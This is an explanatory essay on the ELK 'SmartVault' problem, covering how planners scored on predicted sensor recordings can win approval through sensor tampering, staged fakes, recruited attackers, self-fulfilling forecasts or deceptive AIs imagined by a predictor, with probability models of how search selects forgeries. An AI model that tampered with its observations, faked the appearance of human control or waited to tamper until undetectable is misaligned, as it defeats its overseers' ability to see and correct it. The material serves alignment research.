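# How people misjudge predicted observations when a capable agent shapes what they see

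## Judging a plan by a picture of its future

An AI system that plans ahead has to judge plans before carrying them out. In one family of designs, people do the judging. A learned model predicts what cameras and other sensors would record if the system followed a plan, a person scores the prediction, and the system follows the plan with the best score. Because the person sees only a predicted recording of the outcome, they can approve a plan whose result is bad. The plan's actions also affect what the sensors record, which raises the worry that a powerful search for approval will find such plans.

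The usual illustration comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. The vault has a great many sensors and actuators (machinery that software can operate), which work together in complicated ways to stop even sophisticated thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so trains an AI system to do it.

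### The parts of the system

The *state* is what is true of the world, whether or not any sensor records it. It includes where the diamond is, which bolts are open, and who is standing behind the wall. An *observation* is what a sensor records, such as one frame from the vault's camera. Christiano and colleagues also count a guard who visits the vault and writes a report as a sensor. In the worst case they consider, the AI system incapacitates the guard and writes the report itself.

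Many different states can produce the same observation. A diamond on a pedestal and a good glass copy in its place may give identical frames. *Partial observability* means having the observations but not the full state.

A *predictor*, or world model, takes a sequence of actions and predicts the observations that will follow. Roboticists now build these. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 2,232 hours of robot recordings. The model takes the opening camera views, an instruction and a series of arm movements, and generates a video of what should happen next. A *rollout* is one predicted or executed run of a plan. The *planner* is the search procedure that proposes action sequences and keeps those that score best, and the *agent* is the whole system that acts. The *reviewer* is the person who does the scoring. A reviewer who accepts a bad plan or result gives a *false approval*.

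### How the training works

Alignment researchers use a 2018 version of this design as a point of comparison. It describes a plausible way to build a very capable system, in enough detail that they can ask what would go wrong and whether a safer design could perform as well. The developers train several networks in parallel.

The predictor learns from the record of what the agent has done and observed so far. At each step $t$ it assigns a probability to the next observation $o_t$, using the earlier observations and the actions up to that point, and training pushes up

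$$\sum_t \log p(o_t \mid o_{<t},\, a_{\le t}),$$

the log-probability of what the sensors really did record. An accurate picture of the state helps with this only so far as it helps to predict the next frame.

Meanwhile, people look at sequences of actions with their predicted observations and score each sequence. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those scores, because people could never look at every plan a search considers. The developers show people the sequences that the system currently rates highest. This is sensible, because the reward model's mistakes matter most on the kinds of plans the search is moving toward. But it also means that reviewers spend their time on the predicted observations that the system has most heavily selected for looking good.

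The planning part works roughly like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A policy network suggests actions, and a value network estimates how well things will go from a given point. Monte Carlo tree search then explores a tree of possible futures, concentrating on the branches that look better. The rules of chess determine what follows a move, but here the predictor supplies the observations that follow an action, and the reward model supplies the score. After each search, training adjusts the policy network to suggest the action the search chose and the value network to match the search's estimate, so the next search starts from better guesses. Once training ends, the same kind of search chooses the agent's real actions.

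The SmartVault is a stripped-down version of this. The planner chooses all its actions at once, and Christiano and colleagues invite readers to imagine a brute-force search if that is easier. For a sequence of actions $a$, predicted observations $o$ and a learned score $\hat r$, the planner looks for

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid a)}\big[\hat r(a, o)\big].$$

This formula does not include the state. The owner cares about the diamond, but the planner maximises the expected score of a video of it, together with a list of actions that the reviewer may not understand.

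The same substitution appears in ordinary technical work. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) defines utility as a function of the outcome video and measures a planner by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best available action. By that measure, a planner that swaps in a glass copy has zero regret if the copy looks perfect on screen. The definition is probably harmless for a robot stacking cups in full view of a camera.

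The planner blocks one kind of cheating by scoring predicted futures with its current reward model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. A plan to rewrite the scoring software so that it gives full marks tomorrow gains nothing from the rewrite, because the planner scores the plan with today's software. But they distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input, the information it receives about the state. In the vault, that input is the video, and using the current reward model does not protect it.

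### Where the scoring comes from

The scoring step comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate samples of a system's output, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its outputs score well with the reward model.

An early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. About 900 times, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. This took the person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The method later became famous through ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now being one component of post-training, the stages that make a language model useful after it has learned to predict text.

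An RLHF reviewer usually rates something that already exists, such as a clip or a written answer. The SmartVault's reviewer rates a forecast, which may also be wrong. Partial observability affects both reviewers, and *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses mathematically what RLHF does when training treats a partial view as complete.

### Why anyone would build it

Checking the plan itself would be safer, and for simple plans it works. If the plan is to shut the door when a stranger approaches, the owner can read it and understand why it would help. But the vault's machinery allows combinations that nobody has thought of, and a plan might consist of thousands of small movements whose combined effect no human could work out by reading them. The predicted video of such a plan still takes only a minute to watch. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers,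 describes a thief who reaches the diamond and then seems to vanish. Nobody can say how the vault did it, so the reviewer can judge only whether the diamond is still there at the end.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has to build such a system. They worry that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences turns out to work very well, there may be strong incentives to do it, and someone may deploy the result even at significant risk. How much the SmartVault matters in practice depends a good deal on whether the approach works that well. People already judge predicted videos of robots, as the survey of methods in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) records, but mostly to test the predictor rather than to choose what a powerful agent does next.

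### Four ways to approve a bad plan

Suppose the reviewer watches the predicted video and approves the plan, and the owner then loses the diamond. The mistake could have entered at any of four points, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The picture may omit the decisive fact. For example, the camera points at the pedestal, the plan leaves a service door unlocked at the back, and the video ends an hour before a thief walks in. The video is accurate and the reviewer understands everything in it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in such cases the quality of the outcome cannot be a function of what the reviewer sees, so a reward model cannot learn it from any amount of fitting to the reviewer's scores. They class the problem as tractable, meaning that better methods could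 address it within RLHF.

*Misreading.* Sometimes the fact is in the picture and the reviewer misses it. For example, a reviewer at the end of a long shift may not notice a gloved hand that crosses the corner of the frame for a fifth of a second. Casper and colleagues attribute such slips to limited time, attention and care, and note that reviewers paid per example have a reason to hurry. Casper and colleagues treat tasks that are too hard to judge as a separate and more fundamental problem. In one experiment they cite, people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

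The line between misreading and omission is blurry. A detail in the ninth hour of a video that nobody watches to the end is visible only in principle, and Casper and colleagues note that limits on attention can amount to partial observability. As a workable test, the first reviewer misread the video if a competent person watching it again carefully would reach a different verdict.

*Staging and tampering.* In these cases the prediction is accurate and the reviewer reads it correctly, but the plan, or a thief whom the plan lets in, has arranged for the sensors to record something misleading. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault report, describes a robber who replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. This is staging, because the camera still accurately records what is in the room. In *sensor tampering*, an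 action makes a sensor's record stop reflecting the state it is meant to show. For example, someone might tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens so that the camera no longer receives light from the room. A tamper-proof camera would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a robber from swapping the diamond for a fake.

The swap and the tampering both differ from omission, because a video of a fake diamond is evidence for something false, while a video that does not cover the service door only lacks information about the door. The predictor still predicts the frames correctly, and Christiano and colleagues argue that its internal computation must somehow reflect the swap or the tampering for it to do so. Facts that a model represents internally but does not state in its output are *latent knowledge*, and one proposed safeguard is to train the predictor to answer questions about them.

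It is not always obvious what counts as a fake. Christiano and colleagues treat a quick swap as a central case of robbery. They treat replacing the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms over many years as a non-central case, and they set such borderline cases aside.

A prediction can be false, as when the video shows a steel shutter dropping in front of the thief but the shutter jams on the night. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, use the term *adversarial plan* for one that succeeds in the model's forecast and fails when the agent carries it out. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised until an image classifier confidently gives the wrong label. It fits best when a search has found a case that the model predicts wrongly, but models also make false predictions without such a search. Robot recordings mostly show successful attempts,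 so a model that learns from them tends to predict success. Li and colleagues describe predicted videos in which an object rises with the gripper although the gripper missed it. They tested their own model on 160 altered action sequences. Human annotators found implausible interactions in 48% of its videos before it was trained against such defects, and in 6% afterwards.

False predictions of this sort fool people. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), judges watched predicted videos of 15 action sequences that had failed in reality, and by majority vote judged 8 of them successful. In one sequence, the real gripper let go of a cup but the predicted one kept hold, so a judge who called that video a success would have read it correctly. After the researchers repaired the predictor, the count fell to 0.

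If a predicted video is wrong and the sensors still work, carrying out the plan reveals the error. The camera shows an empty pedestal where the prediction showed a diamond, and the predictor learns from the mismatch. But if the plan leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or a photograph over the lens, the recording matches the prediction frame by frame. Training then reinforces the predictor for an accurate prediction, and a reviewer who checks the recording afterwards approves the plan again.

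Omission and misreading can happen without an adversary. Even a vault that ran through a fixed routine every night would cause both. False predictions can also come from sparse training data. A staged scene does require someone to stage it, but that need not be the agent. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond to the camera. The reviewer sees a diamond and gives a good rating, and training then shifts the agent toward letting thieves do this.

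A search for approval can exploit all four. It keeps whatever scores well, which may include plans that do damage outside the frame, plans whose visible flaws are small and brief, plans that contain a fake, and plans for which the predictor happens to be too optimistic. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. In the same 2017 work that produced the backflip, a robot that should have learned to grasp an object instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The reviewers could not judge depth from the flat images they saw. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a depth cue.

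## Why searching for approval finds misleading pictures

Through ordinary trial and error, the robot in OpenAI's experiment learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera. A second camera angle would have exposed the trick, but a more powerful search might find tricks that no reviewer can detect. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the case for this worry in *My research methodology* (2021). His argument concerns the fuller design that the SmartVault simplifies.

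### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that the predictor understands more than the reviewer. The predictor is trained to forecast camera frames, but almost anything near a camera can affect its later frames. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the wall that holds the camera, which never appears in the picture. A predictor that ignores a crack in that wall will forecast a steady view on the night the bracket gives way. So a good predictor has to model a lot that the reviewer never sees, and Christiano supposes that this could include the code running on somebody's computer.

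A reader's comment on *My research methodology* illustrates the gap with a story about goblins who build an AI as clever as an average human. The goblins want it to assemble furniture, and they rate predicted videos by how much finished furniture they can see. They are bad at keeping track of things that are out of sight, so the AI turns its cameras off, drags in finished pieces from the office next door, and turns the cameras on again. The goblins conclude that it makes furniture by magic, and they reward it. They also keep replacing the furniture that vanishes from the office, so the AI can repeat the trick. Any human would recognize the trick, but human reviewers might be in the goblins' position with a predictor that understands much more than they do.

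Christiano's next premise is that some plans gain influence in ways that are obvious to the predictor but invisible to the reviewer. In his example plan, the AI changes some configuration files, which opens a security hole that people can't understand, and then sends an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. Reviewers see the actions as well as the video, so they could reject the plan if they understood the actions, but Christiano thinks they would often fail to understand them even if the AI were no cleverer than a person. The outside attacker could corrupt the sensors, or a copy of the AI on someone else's server could arrange for this, and the list of the vault's own actions would show only the first steps.

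With enough influence, an agent can control what the sensors record, and a sensor's record has far fewer constraints on it than the world does. To keep the diamond safe, a plan has to defeat every thief. To make the diamond look safe, it only has to get the right pixels into a file. Let $R$ be the set of recordings the vault could produce with its sensors working properly, and let $S$ be the set it could produce if it also controlled the sensors. An agent that controls the sensors can always leave them alone, so $S$ contains everything in $R$, and

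$$\max_{o \in S} \hat r(o) \;\ge\; \max_{o \in R} \hat r(o).$$

The best fake recording therefore scores at least as well as the best honest one, but how much better depends on the goal. If an honest video of a diamond on a pedestal already gets the highest possible score, a fake can only tie with it. The gap is larger for ambitious goals. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI designs a computing cluster and corrupts the benchmarks that estimate the cluster's performance, so it can make up a result that no real cluster could beat.

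Errors in the reward model could widen the gap. The reward model learns from people's ratings of fairly ordinary pictures, and it may give absurdly high scores to pictures unlike any it has seen. Everyday events in a vault rarely produce such pictures, but an agent that controls the camera can produce them at will. Christiano thinks developers could correct the problem by having people rate the odd pictures and retraining the reward model on those ratings, unless the reward model turns out to be very hard to fix. In that case, developers might instead try to make it harder and harder for the system to modify its own observations. They could end up with a system that can control its observations only by physically overpowering people.

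A planner that keeps the highest-scoring plans will keep one that produces a misleading picture if it finds one that outscores everything else. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* offers an analogy from arithmetic. Fermat's test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a random smaller number $a$ and checking whether $a^n$ leaves remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and nearly everything that passes is prime. But a few composite numbers, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of $a$. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17).

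Someone who tests random large numbers will hardly ever find a composite that passes for every $a$. But suppose they ask a computer for a number above 3 that passes for every $a$ and is also a multiple of 3. No prime above 3 is a multiple of 3, so a search that correctly follows the instructions returns a composite, 561. An ambitious goal can have the same effect on a search for plans, by making plans that really succeed rare while plans that only appear to succeed remain available.

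*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn from real rewards instead of predicted ratings. When people send a reward because something in the world has satisfied them, the agent has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrives under either explanation. The agent then has a reason to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

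### Asking only that people stay in control

Nobody knows how to judge from a video whether an entire distant future is good, so an owner might respond by asking reviewers only whether the people in the prediction are still in control, with accurate information and the power to change course. If they are, they can deal with whatever else goes wrong.

Christiano replies that a prediction can show at best whether people *appear* and *feel* in control. Real control also requires that their information is accurate and that others carry out their instructions faithfully, which is hard to check even among humans. If plans are scored on the appearance of control, the highest-scoring plan would take real control away from people and leave them the appearance of it, because real control helps produce attractive pictures later.

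Reviewers could look further ahead, to when the predicted people give an important order, and check whether they get what they want. But then reviewers have to judge whether the result really is what those people want, which is the question the owner hoped to avoid. The predicted people would also rely on screens and reports, as the reviewers do. Christiano's reply is weaker for short plans with small stakes, where real people can give an order, walk over and look at the result.

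### An example with invented numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how selection works. Suppose a planner draws plans at random. One plan in 100 keeps the diamond safe, and its video shows this. One plan in 1,000 loses the diamond but produces a video in which the diamond looks safe. Call this a *forgery*, whether it relies on a fake diamond or on sensor tampering. All other plans visibly fail.

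A reviewer who watches random plans and accepts those that look safe will accept 1.1% of them. Of the accepted plans, 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, are forgeries.

Now let the planner draw $N$ plans and keep the one with the highest score, and suppose that forgeries score higher than honest successes. The planner will choose a forgery whenever it has drawn at least one. Each plan has a 0.999 chance of not being a forgery, so

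$$P(\text{chosen plan is a forgery}) = 1 - 0.999^N.$$

The chance of drawing at least one forgery is 9.5% for 100 plans, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000, even though the reviewer's skill at judging a video and the rate of forgeries stay the same. A draw of 10,000 plans contains about 100 honest successes and about 10 forgeries, and the planner chooses none of the honest ones.

A better reviewer delays this. If the reviewer catches 99% of forgeries and scores them as failures, only one plan in 100,000 is an uncaught forgery, so it takes a hundred times as much search to reach the same risk. The chance of finding at least one uncaught forgery is then 9.5% after searching 10,000 plans, 63% after 100,000 and 99.995% after a million. In general, if a reviewer misses a fraction $m$ of forgeries, it takes $1/m$ times as much search to reach the same risk as with a reviewer who misses them all.

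This reviewer would look excellent in tests on random plans, because only about one in 1,000 accepted plans would be a forgery. But the same reviewer would almost always be wrong about the winning plan in a search over a million plans. In practice, the reward model would have to catch the forgeries in a search that long.

The table gives the chance that the chosen plan is a forgery, and its last two columns change the assumption that forgeries score higher.

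| Plans searched | Forgeries score higher | Forgeries score higher, but the reviewer catches 99% | Forgeries tie with honest successes | Forgeries score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% | 9.1% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 9.1% | almost 0 |

### How the result depends on its assumptions

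Whether search does harm depends on how forgeries score against honest successes. If the two tie and the planner picks among them at random, the risk never rises above 9.1%. If forgeries score lower, the planner chooses one only when it has drawn a forgery and no honest success. That probability is $0.99^N - 0.989^N$, which peaks at about 3.5% near 95 plans and then falls towards zero, so searching beyond that point makes the vault safer. Real scores would vary within each group, and a long search finds the best examples of each. The result can therefore hold even if most forgeries are clumsy, as long as the best few outscore the best honest plans.

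The formula also treats the plans as independent draws. If 10,000 plans are 100 ideas with 100 trivial variations each, the planner has in effect searched 100 plans, and the risk is back to 9.5%. But a planner that learns from its earlier attempts may need far fewer draws than the formula suggests. For example, once a tree search finds a half-convincing forgery, it will use more of its computation to improve that forgery.

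How much a second look helps depends on whether the reviewer's misses are random slips or blind spots. If the reviewer misses 1% of forgeries through random lapses of attention, a second independent look cuts the misses to one in 10,000. But if there is a certain 1% of forgeries the reviewer can't recognise, the same person will miss them again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which works out how to divide computing effort between generating answers and checking them, models the correlation between repeated checks for this reason.

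Correlated mistakes can also limit the risk. Suppose the reviewer has a 1% chance of missing every forgery and a 99% chance of catching them all. The risk is then $0.01 \times (1 - 0.999^N)$, which never goes above 1% however long the search. But if the reviewer does miss every forgery, a long search will fool them nearly every time.

For a search to find a forgery, the planner must also be able to propose one. If forgeries make up a fraction $f$ of the plans it can propose, it has an even chance of finding one after about $0.69/f$ draws. That is about 700 draws when $f$ is one in 1,000 and about 700 million when $f$ is one in a billion.

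A planner could also stop at the first plan that passes, and then forgeries don't need to score higher to cause trouble. In the example, the first plan that passes has a 9.1% chance of being a forgery. Make the task a hundred times harder, so that only one plan in 10,000 really keeps the diamond safe, and that chance rises to 90.9%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula for answers to mathematics problems. Among the answers that pass an imperfect checker, the share that is wrong is

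$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of all attempts that are correct, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the checker passes a wrong answer, and $\rho$ is the share of attempts that pass. When a model fails many times before anything passes, $\rho$ is small and the answer that finally passes is more suspect. Human experts rechecked a sample of passing answers and found that the share of wrong ones did rise with the number of attempts needed.

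*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. A model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks left after many attempts are the hard ones, where a false pass is more likely. If a false pass does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts is zero. Both findings support the statistical argument about selection, but they don't show whether an agent could forge a convincing scene, because the wrong answers that passed were ordinary mistakes.

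A planner could also pick at random from some top fraction of its options instead of taking the top-ranked plan. Cohen and colleagues discuss this method, called quantilization, as a possible solution, though they have concerns about it. In the example, picking at random from the top 1.1% of plans brings the risk back to 9.1%, while picking from the top 0.1% gives only forgeries. The owner would have to know roughly how common forgeries are to choose a safe fraction.

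### Another AI inside the predicted future

So far, the misleading picture has come from the planner's own plan, perhaps with a recruited attacker's help. The predicted world may also contain other powerful agents with their own reasons to mislead whoever reads the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues examine this danger for people who use a predictor without a planner. They agree that planning directly on predicted camera images would probably require some access to the predictor's latent knowledge, and they ask what else a predictor could safely do.

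The main proposal is to ask the predictor for useful human work through *conditioning*. A person specifies an observation, such as a research paper appearing on a certain website next year, and the predictor estimates what would most likely follow or accompany it. Because the person can specify only observations, they can ask for a future in which a camera shows a diamond, but not for one in which the diamond is really there.

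The predictor looks for the most likely explanation of whatever the person specifies. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. Such a game was most likely played by two brilliant humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. Suppose someone asks for a complete solution to AI alignment, published within a year. Humans are unlikely to produce one so quickly, so the predictor may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having written the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The predictor would then output its best guess at that manipulative document.

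The predictor only has to consider that deceptive AI possible, even if it never exists. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect predictors to describe such AIs before anyone builds one. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. They point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would.

They also report an anecdote about a version of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it the title of an article about the future of AI, and it wrote the article. When they prompted it to name the author, it wrote "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because the model's extra training may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI, and it wrote "Sophia" when they asked for the author's name at the beginning of the article.

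There is a limit to how much careful wording can help. Let $q$ be the probability that the predictor gives to a malign superintelligence already existing and being able to fake any observation. If it knew what people would ask to see, it could arrange for exactly that. Let $p$ be the probability that the same observation would arise in an ordinary world. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prediction shows the superintelligence's work is

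$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p}.$$

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that $q$ is 0.1%. A request with a 1% chance of coming true in the ordinary way then gives a 9.1% chance of a fabrication, and a request with a 1 in 100,000 chance gives a 99% chance. So the most impressive requests are the most likely to produce fabrications. The predictor estimates $q$ itself, and the person asking may not know the value.

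Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways around this limit. A person could specify a world in which powerful AI is less likely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a superintelligence that already existed could fake the news of the disaster too. Training only on older data would lower $q$, but it would also discard much of what makes the predictor useful. A person could also split a research project into many short, plausible requests. But if each request independently has a chance $d$ of bringing up a deceptive AI, one will turn up after about $1/d$ requests, for the same reason that a long search finds a forgery. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning can't safely extract work beyond what some group of humans could conceivably produce.

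The predictor could itself produce misleading pictures if people act on its predictions. For example, a forecast that a share price will fall can cause a sell-off that makes the forecast come true. A predictor that accounted for this influence could make its predictions more accurate by choosing self-fulfilling ones. People won't carry out a plan if they can see that its forecast is terrible, so a self-fulfilling forecast usually has to look good. Searching for futures that are easy to predict and attractive to the reader could therefore improve the predictor's accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would produce such a predictor, since its predictions never affected the events in historical data.

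They also describe a more speculative route. A predictor might come to believe that its training data come from cameras inside a computer simulation that some future AI is running. That AI could then influence the predictions by changing the simulation. Wording the request carefully doesn't help, because anything a person specifies could also happen in a simulation.

For a vault that plans one night at a time, these dangers probably add little, because an ordinary night needs no exotic explanation. They matter more if an owner asks for something that would be extraordinary if true, or plans so far ahead that other powerful AIs may have appeared by then.

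### Could forging be harder than doing the task?

ARC's worry is conditional on tampering with sensors being easier than achieving the goal. On a quiet night at the vault, it may well not be, since keeping a door shut is much easier than faking consistent records from a great many sensors. But when a thief comes whom no real defence could stop, faking the records may be the only way to get a good score.

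Owners can make tampering harder by adding sensors and protecting them better, and ARC grants that a modern human rebellion succeeding without a trace is almost unimaginable. ARC is less confident about what a predictor will learn to treat as a sensor reading. If it learns to forecast whatever ends up in a certain data file, anyone who seizes the data centre can rewrite every reading at once, no matter how many cameras there are.

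ARC warns that if developers keep making the sensors harder to tamper with, the system may work well for a long time and then fail suddenly and catastrophically once it is capable enough to tamper with them anyway. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an agent that seeks reward would wait to tamper until people could no longer catch it and shut it down.

A planner could show the same pattern without intending to wait. If a predicted video runs long enough to show the owner discovering a fake, the plan gets a bad score, so the search rejects clumsy forgeries and keeps any that would stay hidden. A long record without detected tampering is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a system that could not yet forge well enough would produce the same record as an honest one.

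A limited search might never reach a forgery. In the invented example, a planner that considers three plans chooses a forgery only 0.3% of the time, and ARC thinks it should be much easier to protect sensors against random actions than against a capable AI. But a planner that does well with only three plans must have a very good source of suggestions, and then it matters how that source produces them. Anything that proposes coherent actions will tend to raise the chance of tampering along with the chance of doing the task. Building an outside agent to do the tampering is also a simple option that is always available. ARC hopes that sensors could be strong enough to resist everything except a deliberate attempt, and that a system making a deliberate attempt must be able to tell tampering from honest work, which would give people something to detect. It considers both parts challenging.

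A commenter on *My research methodology* gave another reason why the example's shares of random plans are a poor guide to any particular planner. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, the commenter noted, but newly finished bridges almost always stand because engineers don't choose designs at random. Another commenter replied that this depends on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for a very capable AI. Counting plans can't settle their disagreement, which is about how good AI designers are.

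Another comment on *My research methodology* proposed assuming that the predictor will very rarely predict that a plan leaves the agent's safety mechanisms untouched when the plan removes them. Experiments could make this assumption more credible. It would help against adversarial plans, which succeed only in the forecast, but not against forgeries, because the predictor forecasts those correctly.

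Christiano thinks this is "pretty likely eventually", but far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He is looking for training methods that work even in the worst case, so he rejects a method as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it leads to an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. A story counts as plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world. That is a sensible standard for deciding what to research, but it gives no estimate of how often real systems would fail.

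Christiano recommends filling in the details of such stories, because this may reveal a contradiction. One of his own stories, about a different training method, required an AI to run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contained the computer running the simulation. That is impossible, although he found that a more complicated version of the story avoided the contradiction. For the vault, a detailed story would specify who would forge the frames and with what resources, whether the predictor could foresee the forgery, and whether the forged video would score higher than an honest one of an untouched diamond.

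## Mathematical models of a reviewer with a partial view

Whether a forged video outscores an honest one depends on what the reviewer believes when they see it. A trusting reviewer might give full marks to a video in which the thief vanishes, while a suspicious one might mark it down. *When Your AIs Deceive You* includes the reviewer's beliefs in the mathematics of RLHF and works out which behaviour the training favours. Its reviewers watch recordings of what an agent has done, but the same reasoning applies to predicted recordings if the predictor is accurate.

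### How beliefs enter the score

The model describes a run as a sequence of states $\vec s = s_0, \dots, s_T$. Each state has a reward $R(s)$, which measures how good it is by the reviewer's own standards. The *return* adds up these rewards:

$$G(\vec s) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can give later states less weight. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its true value $J(\pi)$ is the average return of the sequences it produces.

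If the reviewer could see the states themselves, they would watch two sequences and pick the better one. The model assumes that they pick $\vec s$ over $\vec s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec s) - G(\vec s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This is called *Boltzmann rationality*. The reviewer makes more mistakes when the two options are close in value, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 1$, they pick the better sequence 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 98% of the time if it is better by four. Given unlimited comparisons, developers can use these percentages to calculate the difference in return between any two sequences. That fixes $G$ up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. So with enough comparisons, random mistakes by a reviewer who sees everything don't prevent developers from identifying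 the best policy.

A reviewer with a partial view sees only a sequence of observations $\vec o$. They form a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which is the probability they give to each state sequence after watching the recording, and they compare recordings by the return they expect. The main results assume that a given state always produces the same observation, so each state sequence $\vec s$ has exactly one recording, $O(\vec s)$. The reviewer then treats the sequence as if it were worth

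$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) = \sum_{\vec s'} B(\vec s' \mid O(\vec s))\, G(\vec s').$$

This is the apparent return, and its average under a policy is the apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. Ordinary RLHF assumes that the reviewer saw the states, so with unlimited data it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$ and treats the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ as optimal.

In the vault example, suppose that a real diamond is worth 10 points and a glass copy −10, and that the reviewer is 90% sure that anything that looks like the diamond is real (these numbers are invented). The real diamond and the copy then both have an apparent return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so training does not favor either. The reviewer underrates the real diamond by 2 points and overrates the copy by 18.

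### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For a single sequence, the *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the shortfall in the other direction:

$$E^+(\vec s) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s) - G(\vec s)), \qquad E^-(\vec s) = \max(0,\, G(\vec s) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)).$$

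At most one of the two is above zero for any sequence, so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$. Averaging over the sequences that a policy produces gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi).$$

*When Your AIs Deceive You* uses these errors to define two ways a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has both a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value than the reference. It shows *overjustification* if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value than the reference, which means it gives up something the reviewer cares about to reduce their doubts. The paper illustrates overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending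 the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but leave no time to plan.

The central theorem compares a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that is best by apparent value with a policy $\pi^*$ that is best by true value. If neither is also best by the other measure, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$. The proof takes a few lines. By assumption, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so the gap $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ than for $\pi^*$. Writing both gaps in terms of the errors and rearranging gives

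$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] > 0.$$

Since the two brackets have a positive sum, at least one of them must be positive. If the left bracket is positive, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if the right bracket is positive, it meets the definition of overjustification.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so it establishes little. It doesn't predict how often RLHF will pick a bad policy or how much return the reviewer will lose. But it needs no assumption about how clever the agent is or what it intends. "Deceptive" here follows a philosophical definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which a blind search can do. The result also covers direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains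 a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

A policy can inflate or overjustify even in response to things it didn't cause. In one of the paper's smaller examples, some runs start in a bad state. The training favours moving quickly to a state that leaves the reviewer unsure how the run began. When the starting state is good, the training can favour a wasteful detour that shows the reviewer this.

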